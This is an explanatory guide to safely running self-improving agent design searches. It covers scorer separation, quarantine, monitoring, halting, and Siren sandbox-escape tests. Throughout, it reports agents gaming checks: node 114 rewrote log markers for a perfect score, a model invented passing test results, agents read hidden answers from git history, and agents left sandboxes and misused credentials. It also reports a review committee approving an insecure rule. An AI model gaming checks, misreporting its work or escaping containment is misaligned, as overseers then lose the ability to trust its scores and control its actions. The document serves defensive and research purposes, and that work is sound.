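Recorded responses work well for research questions that a fixed set of web pages can answer. Every candidate gets the same pages, which makes scores easier to compare. But a candidate that searches in an unexpected way will request pages that nobody saved, and may get a low score for a good idea. Some recording tools fetch missing pages from the live web, and the operator has to switch this off.

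Simulations can respond to a candidate's actions. A simulated shop, for example, can accept an order, reduce its stock and send a confirmation to a simulated mailbox, so the candidate can make a mistake and try to correct it. However, someone has to build the simulation, and a search may find designs that exploit its faults. Invented companies should have web addresses reserved for examples, such as those ending in "example.com", to avoid the kind of name clash that occurred in Anthropic's exercises.

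A live test should use accounts and services whose owners have agreed to it, such as mailboxes belonging to the project's staff or a code repository created for the test. A website owner's consent doesn't cover the site's users, so a forum is a poor choice.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a useful way to limit live actions, which GitHub uses in its own system for agents. The agent can read from the service while it runs, but the system holds back anything the agent tries to write. After the agent exits, the system checks whether each action is of a permitted type, limits the number of actions, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. Because the agent never sees the effects of its actions, this method can't test tasks that depend on them, such as answering a reply to an email the agent sent.

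The number of actions also needs a limit across the whole search. GitHub gives the example of allowing at most three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. Over 2,850 runs, that would allow 8,550, enough to overwhelm the maintainers of almost any project.

Purchases also need protection against repetition. When an agent uses a tool that runs on the host, Inspect's bridge normally allows one execution for each call the model proposes, with exactly the proposed details. If the scaffold repeats an order after a connection error, the bridge refuses the second attempt until the model proposes it again. The operator has to switch this rule off for agents that write programs to call the tools, so those candidates should make purchases only in a simulated shop.

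## Protecting the scorer, the tasks and the archive

Even a perfect sandbox protects only the machine. The search still collects a score, a log and a new design from each trial, and a candidate can corrupt all three without touching a forbidden file. The search then selects parents using false scores and copies the fault into their descendants.

### How node 114 got a perfect score

Zhang and colleagues documented such a case in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes only pretended to use its tools when its context had grown very long. In one log, it wrote out a command for running six tests and a report that all six had passed, but no test had run. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, adds in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such invented logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its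 changes as tested.

The researchers used the search to try to fix this problem, running it for 150 iterations and testing each agent on 3 SWE-bench tasks. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations and, if it had none, up to one more for using tools in every model call. Its score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

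One candidate, node 96, scored 1.67 without cheating. Node 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had replaced the markers with another log format, although its instructions said not to change them. The check reported success because it found no markers, even though the model could still invent tool calls.

The agent could do all this without leaving the sandbox, because its job was to edit its own code, which included the code that wrote the log. The edit also looked like tidying up, since a comment in it described the new entries as a structured format. Sakana AI says the archive's record of every change made the problem easy to spot.

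Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They found that objective hacking happened more often when agents could see these functions, though they give no rates. Hiding a check is therefore worthwhile, but node 114 defeated a hidden one. The instructions mentioned the markers, and the check relied on evidence that the candidate's own code produced.

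Records kept outside the candidate would have survived this edit. The model gateway keeps every reply, and the host can record which programs start in the sandbox. If a reply contains a report of six passing tests but the host recorded no test run, the report is false, whatever format the agent uses for its log.

### Altered code in released searches

Node 114 came from a special experiment, but similar edits may be common in ordinary searches. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to flag edits in the released runs of several systems that broke a rule for running, scoring, selecting or recording candidates. They illustrate the problem with a two-line edit, hidden among harmless ones, that overwrites the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

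| System | Iterations with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits still active in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 84.6% | Unknown, because the released files don't show ancestry |
| AFlow, a search over workflows | 18.3% | 0.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 5.2 |

These rates probably overstate deliberate or useful cheating. Under the definition, an edit counts regardless of the model's intent or whether it helped the candidate, so an ordinary record-keeping bug can qualify. Meta Agent Search has the highest rate, although its candidates are single functions that don't normally contain the scorer.

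In a test with known answers, the auditing model found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a change contained ten such harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 48%. But the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms.

The exact rates are less useful than the finding that later agents can inherit flagged edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still active in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The search doesn't select against a fault that doesn't lower the score.

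### Answers within the candidate's reach

A candidate can also get a false score without editing anything, by finding the answers. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, September 2026) reports that answers were exposed in both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. For Polyglot-style exercises, the agent received a repository with instructions and an unfinished program. The set-up had reset the visible files to a version without the hidden tests and reference solution, but a later version in the repository's history still contained them, and an agent with a shell can read that history.

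Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in some preliminary runs. Roesner and Kohno repaired both systems by deleting the history in the agent's container, and Hyperagents' developers confirmed the problem and the fix. The published scores may still be right, because the older models in those experiments may never have used the leak. But the leak shows that a task set-up can seem sound for months and fail when someone switches to a stronger model.

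The public benchmark SWE-Bench Pro has had the same fault. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), its official containers can retain history from after the task's starting point. The paper proposes running each task with and without that history, with identical visible files, so that any systematic difference in scores measures the effect of the leak. An operator can use the same comparison to check whether old scores in an archive are still usable.

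*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a ban on two commands that display version history. For agents that can still run them, the researchers search the run's log afterwards and count a successful run as failed if either command appears in it. Other commands can reveal the same information, so deleting the history is safer. The test set-up in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) automatically deletes each task's history and creates a new one that contains only the faulty version.

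Deleting the local history doesn't help if the agent can download it again, so blocking network access protects the score as well as outsiders. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model on many such tasks, reports an audit of 66 sessions run after the researchers had removed the history. In 24 of them, the agent fetched the repository or the finished fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. This raised the average over all 66 to about 0.24, nearly five times the average for sessions without the download.

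Answers can also leak through feedback. In 60 of the environments that *Avalon-M1* covers, the agent received some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback messages, tool results or errors. One environment listed every hidden test by name after a failed submission. The researchers now limit feedback to correctness, scores and counts.

### Separating the scorer from the candidate

These cases lead to three rules. The operator should score outside the candidate's sandbox, add the answers only after the candidate has stopped, and keep logs and limits where the candidate can't change them.

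In one possible procedure for a coding task, the candidate edits the repository in its sandbox until it finishes or runs out of time. The operator's software then stops every process there, copies the changed files out as plain data and destroys the sandbox. It puts those files into a clean copy of the repository in a new sandbox, adds the hidden tests and runs them. A small program outside both sandboxes reads the results and records the score.

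*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) likewise recommends running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent can't read. In one case it reports, an agent found the hidden tests and the finished solution in its container and submitted a patch identical to the official one.

The order of the steps matters because a candidate can leave a program running in the background. The environments in *Avalon-M1* now copy the tests into a randomly named directory at submission and delete them afterwards. This protects the tests if the candidate has fully stopped, but a background program could watch for new files. A new sandbox removes this risk. The operator should copy into it only the files that the task allows the candidate to change. Otherwise, a modified test configuration could make the new sandbox skip the tests.

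The candidate's output still runs beside the tests in the scoring sandbox, where it might read them or replace a test function in memory. The expected answers should therefore stay outside that sandbox too, if possible. The trusted program can send in an input, collect the output and compare it with the answer. This works for ARC grids and most FunSearch functions, but not for tests that call the internal parts of a software library. For those tests, the program can at least check that the expected number ran. It should also count a missing result as a failure. A scorer that didn't do this gave GenProg credit for deleting files.

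The table shows who needs access to what. The editor is the program that writes the next candidate. In a self-modifying system, it needs the same isolation as any other candidate.

| Item | Candidate during the trial | Scoring sandbox | Editor of the next candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and starting files | A disposable copy | A clean copy | May read |
| Hidden tests | No access | Added after the candidate has stopped | No access |
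| Reference solution | No access | No access | No access |
| Official log of model calls and processes | No access | No access | May read a filtered copy |
| Score and resource limits | No access | No access | May read training scores |
| Archive | No access | No access | May read approved entries |

The editor still needs some feedback from earlier runs, so *EvoSkill v2* (2026) divides the tasks into training, validation and test sets before the search starts. The machine that writes new skills for the agent receives the training attempts and their scores, but never the validation or test attempts. The software that coordinates the search enforces this separation, so the editor can't remove it. The division also has to stay fixed, because an editor that could change it might raise the score by dropping tasks the agent fails.

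These protections don't help if the scorer itself is wrong. *EvoSkill v2* leaves the scorer to the user for this reason and recommends checking it before the search. In a basic check, which takes minutes, the operator submits an empty answer, a wrong one, a correct one and one of an unexpected type or length, and looks at the scores.

Some searches change the scorer on purpose. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which a code reviewer evolves together with the coding agents it grades. According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), the system freezes each evaluator for a period, and a new one takes over only after passing a check against held-out correct answers. The held-out answers then serve as the fixed scorer, so they need the protection described here. If the coding agents could influence them, the agents and the reviewer could drift together towards high scores for bad work.

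### Tasks as untrusted input

We have assumed so far that the tasks are not malicious. But many groups download their tasks, and a benchmark usually comes with its own test code. That code is also untrusted and should run in the scoring sandbox, without access to keys or private data. Only the small program that reads the results has to be the operator's own.

Poisoned tasks can also do harm by changing what the search learns, which no sandbox would block. Roesner and Kohno tested this in the same paper, taking the idea from Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which described a compiler that hides a back door in the programs it produces, including new versions of itself. In their scenario, the attacker controls only the tasks and their scoring, for example by publishing an altered copy of a known benchmark. The model and the first agent are clean.

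The researchers prepared matching clean and poisoned sets of five programming tasks. The poisoned set led the search to favour the insecure habit of skipping the check of a website's identity, which lets an attacker intercept the connection. Three self-modifying systems evolved on these tasks for 4 to 12 generations. They then gave the evolved agents ten neutral tasks, three times each, and counted how often the resulting code was insecure.

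| System and model | After poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | Not run |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with changed prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
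| Darwin Gödel Machine with changed prompt, gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with changed prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not run |

The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack in its original form. Its agents are prompted to make general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and preliminary runs with that prompt produced no tool that wrote insecure code. The researchers had to change the prompt to encourage reusable code. Even then, the outcome depended on the model. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced an insecure tool, but the agent never used it. Zhang and colleagues had apparently written the original prompt to prevent over-specialisation, so the protection was a side effect.

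The figures are strong evidence about the particular agents tested but weaker evidence about how reliably the attack works, because all 30 trials in a run test the same evolved agent. The attack succeeded in both evolutions with Hyperagents, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a success rate as low as 22%. The researchers had also chosen the insecure habit after others failed in early tests. A hidden back door, for instance, carried over to neutral tasks in only one run, where it appeared in 12 of 30 trials. Every task in the poisoned set also encouraged the same habit, so it is unknown whether a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark would be enough.

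But the habit spread beyond tasks that resembled the poisoned ones. The researchers wrote five more tasks that involved a web connection only in a minor step, such as installing a package, and the affected agents wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 trials. A second insecure habit, accepting signed data without checking the signature, appeared in 43 of 48 trials with the changed Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 of 48 with Hyperagents and 15 of 48 with the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

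This could also happen without an attacker. Test environments often contain shortcuts that would be unsafe elsewhere, and a search that has to work around one may turn the workaround into a general rule.

### A review committee that approved the change

The Self-Improving Coding Agent guards against bad modifications by having three language models with different prompts review each proposal before the system adopts it. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three supported making the insecure practice universal. They raised objections about complexity and testing but none about security.

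In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The committee asked the agent to simplify the guidance, and the insecure rule stayed unchanged in the final agent. Nobody had told the reviewers to consider security, and the rule raised the score.

Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto any change that raised security issues. In the first generation, it approved the insecure rule, partly because secure code would fail the tests. Half of the neutral solutions were insecure afterwards. In the next generation, the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single experiment, but it suggests that a security reviewer shouldn't see the score or be told what the tests reward. A veto should also block the change automatically, since a recommendation can be overruled in favor of a higher score.

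### Why clean tasks may not undo the damage

An operator who discovers poisoned tasks might replace them and let the search continue. The researchers tried this with one affected agent from each system, continuing its evolution on clean tasks, on a general security benchmark with a relevant task added, or on tasks that specifically penalised the insecure habit. The table shows how often the agents still wrote insecure code afterwards.

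| Tasks in the continued search | Darwin Gödel Machine with changed prompt | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean versions of the poisoned tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks aimed at this habit | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Clean tasks failed because insecure code passes them as well as secure code does, so the search didn't select against the habit. The security benchmark failed because its added task didn't indicate that a secure connection was involved. Unlike the neutral tasks, that task didn't trigger the insecure rule, so the agent passed about half the time.

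Only the last set worked, and the researchers could write it because they knew exactly what was wrong. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the insecure instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept it in a weaker, conditional form, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a secure tool but kept the insecure one.

Prevention is therefore much easier than repair. An operator should record where each task came from, keep a fixed copy and check that later runs use the same files. Someone should read a sample of the tasks and work out what a program has to do to pass them. Security scanners can check the reference solutions and the evolved agent for known insecure practices, and Roesner and Kohno expect that they would easily have found this one. They also suggest combining an outside benchmark with private tasks that reward properties the agent should keep. The private tasks should set a minimum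 score that the agent must reach, instead of counting towards an average.

### Recording ancestry

If a faulty agent gets through, the operator needs to know which other agents it has affected. Zhang and colleagues kept a complete record of code changes and evaluations for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly so that they could roll back changes. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes the archive of Hyperagents as a tree that stores agents, scores and parent-child links. Earlier agents remain available as parents, so a faulty one can produce new descendants long after it was added.

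A tree of parents isn't always enough to trace a fault. The Mendel Gödel Machine sometimes edits an agent using a log from an agent in another lineage. According to Liu and colleagues, the editor adapts the other agent's behaviour without copying its source code, and the archive attaches the child only to its main lineage. Suppose agent 12 passes a fault to agent 31. If the search later uses a log from agent 31 to improve agent 40, the fault can spread to agent 40's lineage, but the tree shows no link between agents 31 and 40.

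In Meta Agent Search, any earlier design may have influenced any later one, because the meta agent sees the whole archive.

Each archive entry should list everything the editor received, including code, logs and scores from other agents. It should also give the versions of the model, the tasks, the scorer and the sandbox image. The search software has to write this entry, because a candidate that could edit the record of its own ancestry could hide a fault.

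### Quarantine, rollback and fresh tests

A new candidate should first enter a quarantine area, where the search can't use it as a parent or show its text to an editor. It can leave once the trusted program has confirmed its score and the operator's checks have found nothing suspicious. Candidates with unusually good results should stay longer. Node 114 reached a perfect score from a lineage of two edits, and holding every perfect score for inspection would have stopped it. This rule would also delay real breakthroughs, but the search could still use them after inspection.

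An older agent that comes under suspicion should also go into quarantine, because deleting it would destroy the evidence needed to trace the fault. How much else must be quarantined depends on where the fault lies.

| Fault in | Agents to quarantine | Scores to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | The candidate, its descendants and every agent whose editor saw its code or logs, with their descendants | Any that it could have altered |
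| The scorer | Those that exploited the fault, with everything they influenced | Every score since the fault appeared |
| A task | Every agent whose editor saw the task or a log from it, with everything those agents influenced | All remaining scores, without the task |

A rollback then returns the search to the last agents that the fault can't have reached. Removing only the agent in which someone noticed the problem isn't enough, because its relatives could reintroduce it. If a poisoned task was there from the start, the original agent may be the only one left.

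Replacing 30 agents would cost around $8,000 at about $275 per agent, the average in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. To reduce this cost, the operator can take useful edits from the discarded agents, review them one by one and apply them to a clean ancestor. A small improvement to a file editor is easy to transfer this way, but a long set of instructions that the model has rewritten many times is harder because the fault may be in a single phrase.

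The operator should retest any archived agent with the current tasks and scorer before the search reuses it. The experiment with changed permission rules showed that rescoring alone can miss unsafe programs, so the new tests need to include tasks that the search has never used. The wording of those tasks should also vary, as the security benchmark's failure shows.

Frequent misbehavior is easy to find by repeating trials. Even the partly repaired Darwin Gödel Machine agent, which wrote insecure code in 8 of 30 trials, would have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent trials. If an agent misbehaves in only 1% of trials, the operator needs about 300 trials to have the same chance of seeing it misbehave.

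## Approving, watching and stopping a search

### Whether the search will pay for itself

The surest way to avoid the risks of a design search is not to run it, so an operator should start by working out what the search is worth. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* compares the cost per correct answer of designed and existing agents. A designed agent costs C₀ + n · c′ in total, where C₀ is the cost of producing and testing the candidates, c′ is the cost of one answer and n is the number of questions it will answer in use. Suppose it gets a share a′ of them right, while the best existing agent gets a share a right at a cost of c per answer. The new agent is then cheaper per correct answer once

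n > C₀ / (c · a′/a − c′).

If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself.

For example, suppose an existing agent costs 2 cents per answer and gets 50% right, a new one costs 2.2 cents and gets 60% right, and the search cost $30. The new agent pays off after 15,000 questions. If an engineer also spends a day on containment, at $600, it pays off only after 315,000. At 2.4 cents per answer, the new agent would never pay off.

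The researchers tested searches similar to Meta Agent Search on four sets of questions. For reading comprehension and general knowledge, the search broke even after about 15,000 questions, but only when the meta agent ignored its own earlier designs. For multilingual mathematics and graduate-level science, no amount of use justified the cost. Their search cost, C₀, covers only proposing and evaluating candidates, so adding the cost of containment would raise the break-even point.

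Withholding earlier designs from the meta agent also produced better agents. The best agents averaged 55.9% on the test questions when the meta agent was given only the seven starting agents, compared with 52.2% when it was given the whole archive, as in Meta Agent Search. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The simpler search also has a safety advantage, because a meta agent that is never given earlier candidates can't copy their faults or follow instructions hidden in their text. It is a sensible first choice for question answering.

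A search may be easier to justify for coding agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain was much larger, from 20% to 50% of tasks solved, and a fixed bug can be worth far more than the cost of the model calls used to fix it. A research group may also want to study the search itself, in which case the number of questions doesn't matter.

### Evidence to require before the start

Before a search starts, someone should write down why it is safe enough to run. Other industries call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

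In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

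Under the plan described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and attack every service the model can touch. They would keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. A live monitor would alert a person on call and automatically pause a run that looked dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether these measures would be enough but considers them far ahead of current practice.

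A small research group can't attack its sandbox with unreleased frontier models, but it can adopt most of the rest in a document of two or three pages. The document needs to include the worst action a candidate can take, a test of each boundary, the conditions for stopping the search, and the name of the person who can stop it.

To find the worst available action, the operator lists everything a candidate can read, change, send or spend, and assumes that it will do the most damaging thing on the list. The operator then repeats this, assuming that one boundary has failed. The list should include information that nobody meant to provide. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite countermeasures. The agent also inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed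 part of the institute's research timeline.

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a seven-layer taxonomy relevant to the boundary tests. The tests in the table are suggestions for a design search, and each runs from inside the sandbox.

| Layer | Test before the start |
|---|---|
| Separation from the host | Look for a marker file that exists only on the host |
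| Resource limits | Start too many processes, fill the disk, sleep past the time limit |
| Files | Try to change the scorer and a reference file |
| Network | Try to reach an outside server that the group owns |
| Credentials | Search files, memory and environment variables for keys |
| Permitted actions | Request a forbidden model or tool from the gateway |
| Records | Break a rule and time how long the alert takes to reach a person |

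The taxonomy also rates how strongly each layer is enforced, from 0 to 4. A setting that the candidate can ignore, such as a proxy address in an environment variable, rates 1. A rule that the kernel enforces and nobody can reverse once it applies rates 3. These ratings describe only the mechanism, so a badly configured firewall can rate well and still let everything through. Anthropic seems to have learned the same lesson from its July incidents. According to Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape*, the company now checks for escape routes before each run.

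The person with authority to stop the search should not have a paper or product that depends on it, and must be allowed to stop first and investigate afterwards. When OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June, the on-call staff advised that the run could continue, and the attack on Hugging Face followed two weeks later.

Approval should expire when the model changes. By 1 December, OpenAI had proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. A small group could apply a simpler version by repeating its boundary tests and review whenever it switches to a stronger model.

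### What to record and when to halt

The host and the gateway should record every model call, every process, every permitted or denied connection, the money spent, and the limits in force at the start and end of each run. The operator also needs a log of alerts and of who decided what.

How much to stop depends on what happened. If a candidate tries something forbidden and a boundary holds, stopping the run is usually enough. If related candidates try the same thing, the scaffold is a likely cause, so the search should stop using that lineage. If a boundary fails, the whole search has to stop because every candidate may be able to get through.

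| Signal | Stop the run | Stop the lineage | Stop the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied connections | Repeated attempts, or an address that a trusted agent never contacts | Related candidates try the same address | Unrelated candidates try it, or any forbidden connection succeeds |
| Unexpected spending | The run reaches its limit | Descendants cost several times as much as their ancestor | The provider's bill exceeds the gateway's total |
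| Changed limits | Any attempt to change one | The attempt is part of the inherited code | A change took effect |
| Sudden jump in score | No, but hold the candidate for inspection | Inspection finds objective hacking | The scorer itself is faulty |
| Missing logs or a silent monitor | The log of one run stops | Not applicable | The monitor stops working |

Denied connections are often harmless, since many development tools check for updates. The operator can run a trusted agent on the same tasks first and list the addresses its tools contact. A bill larger than the total recorded by the gateway is more worrying, because it suggests someone is using the key without going through the gateway.

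A jump in score is harder to judge because scores vary by chance. If a parent and child each attempt m tasks and both really solve a share a of them, the difference between their measured scores has a standard error of about

√(2a(1 − a)/m).

With 60 tasks and a = 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so an alarm set at three standard errors would trigger at a jump of 27 points. If each search had 80 candidates no better than their parents, the alarm would go off by chance in about one in nine searches. With only 20 tasks, the threshold would be 47 points, which few cheats would reach. In a search with so few tasks, someone should inspect every new best candidate instead.

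### The delay between an event and its detection

Suppose a search keeps 200 runs going in parallel and each takes an hour. If raising an alert and stopping the search takes 20 minutes, about 67 more runs will begin before it stops. If nobody sees the alert until morning, ten hours later, 2,000 more will begin. A search of 2,850 runs, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, would finish in little more than 14 hours, so a weekly review would come too late to stop any of it.

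Most of the delay in finding an incident can come before anyone starts looking. Some of the break-ins at Anthropic had gone unnoticed since April, but the company identified all three incidents the day after it began reviewing its transcripts.

Reviewers don't need to read every transcript. In a later and much larger review, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the known incidents again and no others as severe. Operators can do the same while a design search runs, by checking every log for suspicious patterns and having a model read the flagged ones.

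Someone still has to review the alerts. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 runs, checking the 100 false alarms at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic observed people paying less attention when software constantly asks for their approval. The same could easily happen with alerts. Automatic pauses help because a paused run can wait for a decision without doing further damage.

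Stopping takes time too. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and give the order.

An operator should stop a search in an order that preserves the evidence. First, the gateway blocks all model calls so that agents can't choose new actions. Programs they have already started may continue, so the host next cuts the network and freezes every sandbox. The operator then revokes the keys and copies the logs. Someone should practise and time this procedure with harmless candidates before the search, because ending the main search program may leave its containers running.

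### Siren: will an agent use a way out?

Boundary tests show whether an agent can get out of its sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 24 November 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, reports how often agents try when a way out exists. The evaluation gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside.

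Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents would escape their sandboxes. The researchers built more than 1,700 scenarios from 26 sandboxes, which ranged from light process separation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox had a configuration error or a publicly known vulnerability that was easy to find, so the test measured willingness more than hacking skill. The model received an ordinary system administration task, which was sometimes impossible to finish from inside. The researchers placed a file, a credential or an imitation internet service that would help outside the sandbox. Some instructions stressed urgency or told the model to search thoroughly, but none gave it permission to leave. A second, secure sandbox surrounded the first, so an escape did no real harm.

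O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of cases, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. This includes cases where the model only looked around outside or tried to. The researchers separately counted "misaligned use", where the model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. This occurred in 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios with the four recent models, 12.7% with Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% with Claude Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task allowed this.

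An operator can't multiply these rates by the number of runs in a search, because the scenarios were designed to tempt the models, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The researchers also couldn't fully explain why the newer models did better. Training against crossing boundaries probably helped, but Infobae reports that it doesn't account for all the improvement in Mythos 5.2.

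The simplest countermeasure was a plain description of the sandbox with six rules, including ones that prohibited the model from reading the host's files, using credentials unrelated to the task or sending data to unapproved destinations. If the task needed access that the model didn't have, the model had to stop and say so. The table combines the results reported in Clubic and in The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*.

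| Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | 68 to 96% fewer cases of reaching outside; about 2% or less remained with recent models, almost a quarter with Mythos 5 |
| A tool for reporting weaknesses | Cases of reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| The reporting tool and a second tool for viewing earlier reports | Recent models reached outside in 1.1 to 10% of scenarios |
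| Rules, tools and an automatic check of each command | No misaligned use with five of the six models, 0.1% with Mythos 5; two models completed about 9% fewer tasks |

The rules take minutes to write, so any search with shell access should use them. But one model given the same rules still reached outside in almost a quarter of scenarios, so an operator can't assume they will work equally well with another model.

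### Do the rules survive a search that rewrites prompts?

Siren tested fixed instructions, but a design search may edit them and could remove the rules for at least two reasons. A meta agent might delete them as clutter, much as the model in STOP removed call limits for "simplification". Selection might also favour agents without the rules. If the full set of countermeasures reduces completed tasks by 9%, an agent that would solve 55% of its tasks without them solves only 50% with them. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule, the agent without them would be about 1.25 times as likely to become a parent as the agent with them. If each generation replaced the last, agents without them would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 21 generations. An archive that keeps old agents would slow this down, and the 9% loss affected only two models.

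The search may also add text that encourages escape. O'Rahilly and Kaviani repeated the test with parts of the tempting text removed. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that wording about searching more widely and thoroughly may have prompted the models to reach outside the sandbox. A meta agent trying to raise a score could easily write such wording, because persistence also helps with legitimate tasks.

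The operator should therefore keep the rules in the gateway, so that the gateway can add them to every model call and the search can't delete them. The search can still contradict them later in the prompt, and the candidate's code can try a forbidden path without calling the model. Exame also cites Anthropic documentation for the point that a model's behaviour is not a security control. In the list of the worst actions available to the candidate, the operator should assume that it ignores every rule.

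A small version of Siren could measure the erosion. Every ten generations, the operator would run the starting agent and the current best agent 50 times each with the same model. Each run would take place in a weakened sandbox inside a secure one, with a decoy file outside the weakened sandbox. If the starting agent takes the decoy once and the current best agent takes it ten times, the search has probably made the rules less effective, even if their text is still there.

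### Two plans side by side

In two invented examples, a university group wants to search for agents that answer exam questions, and a company wants a frontier model to improve its coding agents. The sizes and model costs of these searches resemble those of published ones.

| Decision | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 30 Python functions without tools | 80 agents with a shell |
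| Size | 100 questions each, 3,000 runs | About 2,850 coding tasks |
| Model cost | About $150 | About $22,000 |
| Worst action if containment holds | Spend $300 of prepaid credit, corrupt the scores | Damage a copy of private code, misuse the gateway, corrupt the scores |
| Worst action if one boundary fails | Damage an otherwise empty machine | Leak private code or attack another organisation |
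| Isolation | A container on a machine without private data | A microVM on a dedicated computer, with separate network control |
| Who can stop it | A colleague who is not an author | Security staff outside the product team |
| Supervision | Someone present throughout | On-call staff at all hours, automatic pauses |

The university has about 2,000 questions to answer, below the 15,000 at which a search might pay for itself. It goes ahead only because it wants to study the method. The company expects its new agent to solve 60% of 2,000 monthly tasks instead of 50%, at the same cost per task. If each of the 200 extra solutions saves $50 of an engineer's time, the gain is $10,000 a month. The search costs $52,000, including $30,000 of labour for containment, so it pays for itself in a little over five months.

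The university runs 20 candidates at a time and each run takes a minute, so the whole search lasts two and a half hours and one person can watch all of it. A question-answering function needs to contact only the gateway, so the group halts the entire search at the first denied connection, and a false alarm delays the search by only a few minutes.

That rule would be useless for the company, whose agents install software and run network tests all day. The company instead stops a run after repeated attempts, stops a lineage when related agents try the same address, and halts the search if any attempt gets through. With 50 runs at a time and an hour per run, the search needs 57 hours, so it would run overnight. If nobody were on call, the company could pause the search every evening. At eight hours a day, the search would finish in just over seven working days, which is short compared with the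 five-month payback period.

The company also inserts the Siren rules through the gateway and repeats the decoy test. The university's functions have no shell, so it spends that time checking the scorer instead. Before using its best agent, the company has someone outside the project read the scaffold and a sample of its logs. If it switches to a stronger model halfway through, it repeats the boundary tests and the approval.

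### Does strict containment hide the behaviour that matters?

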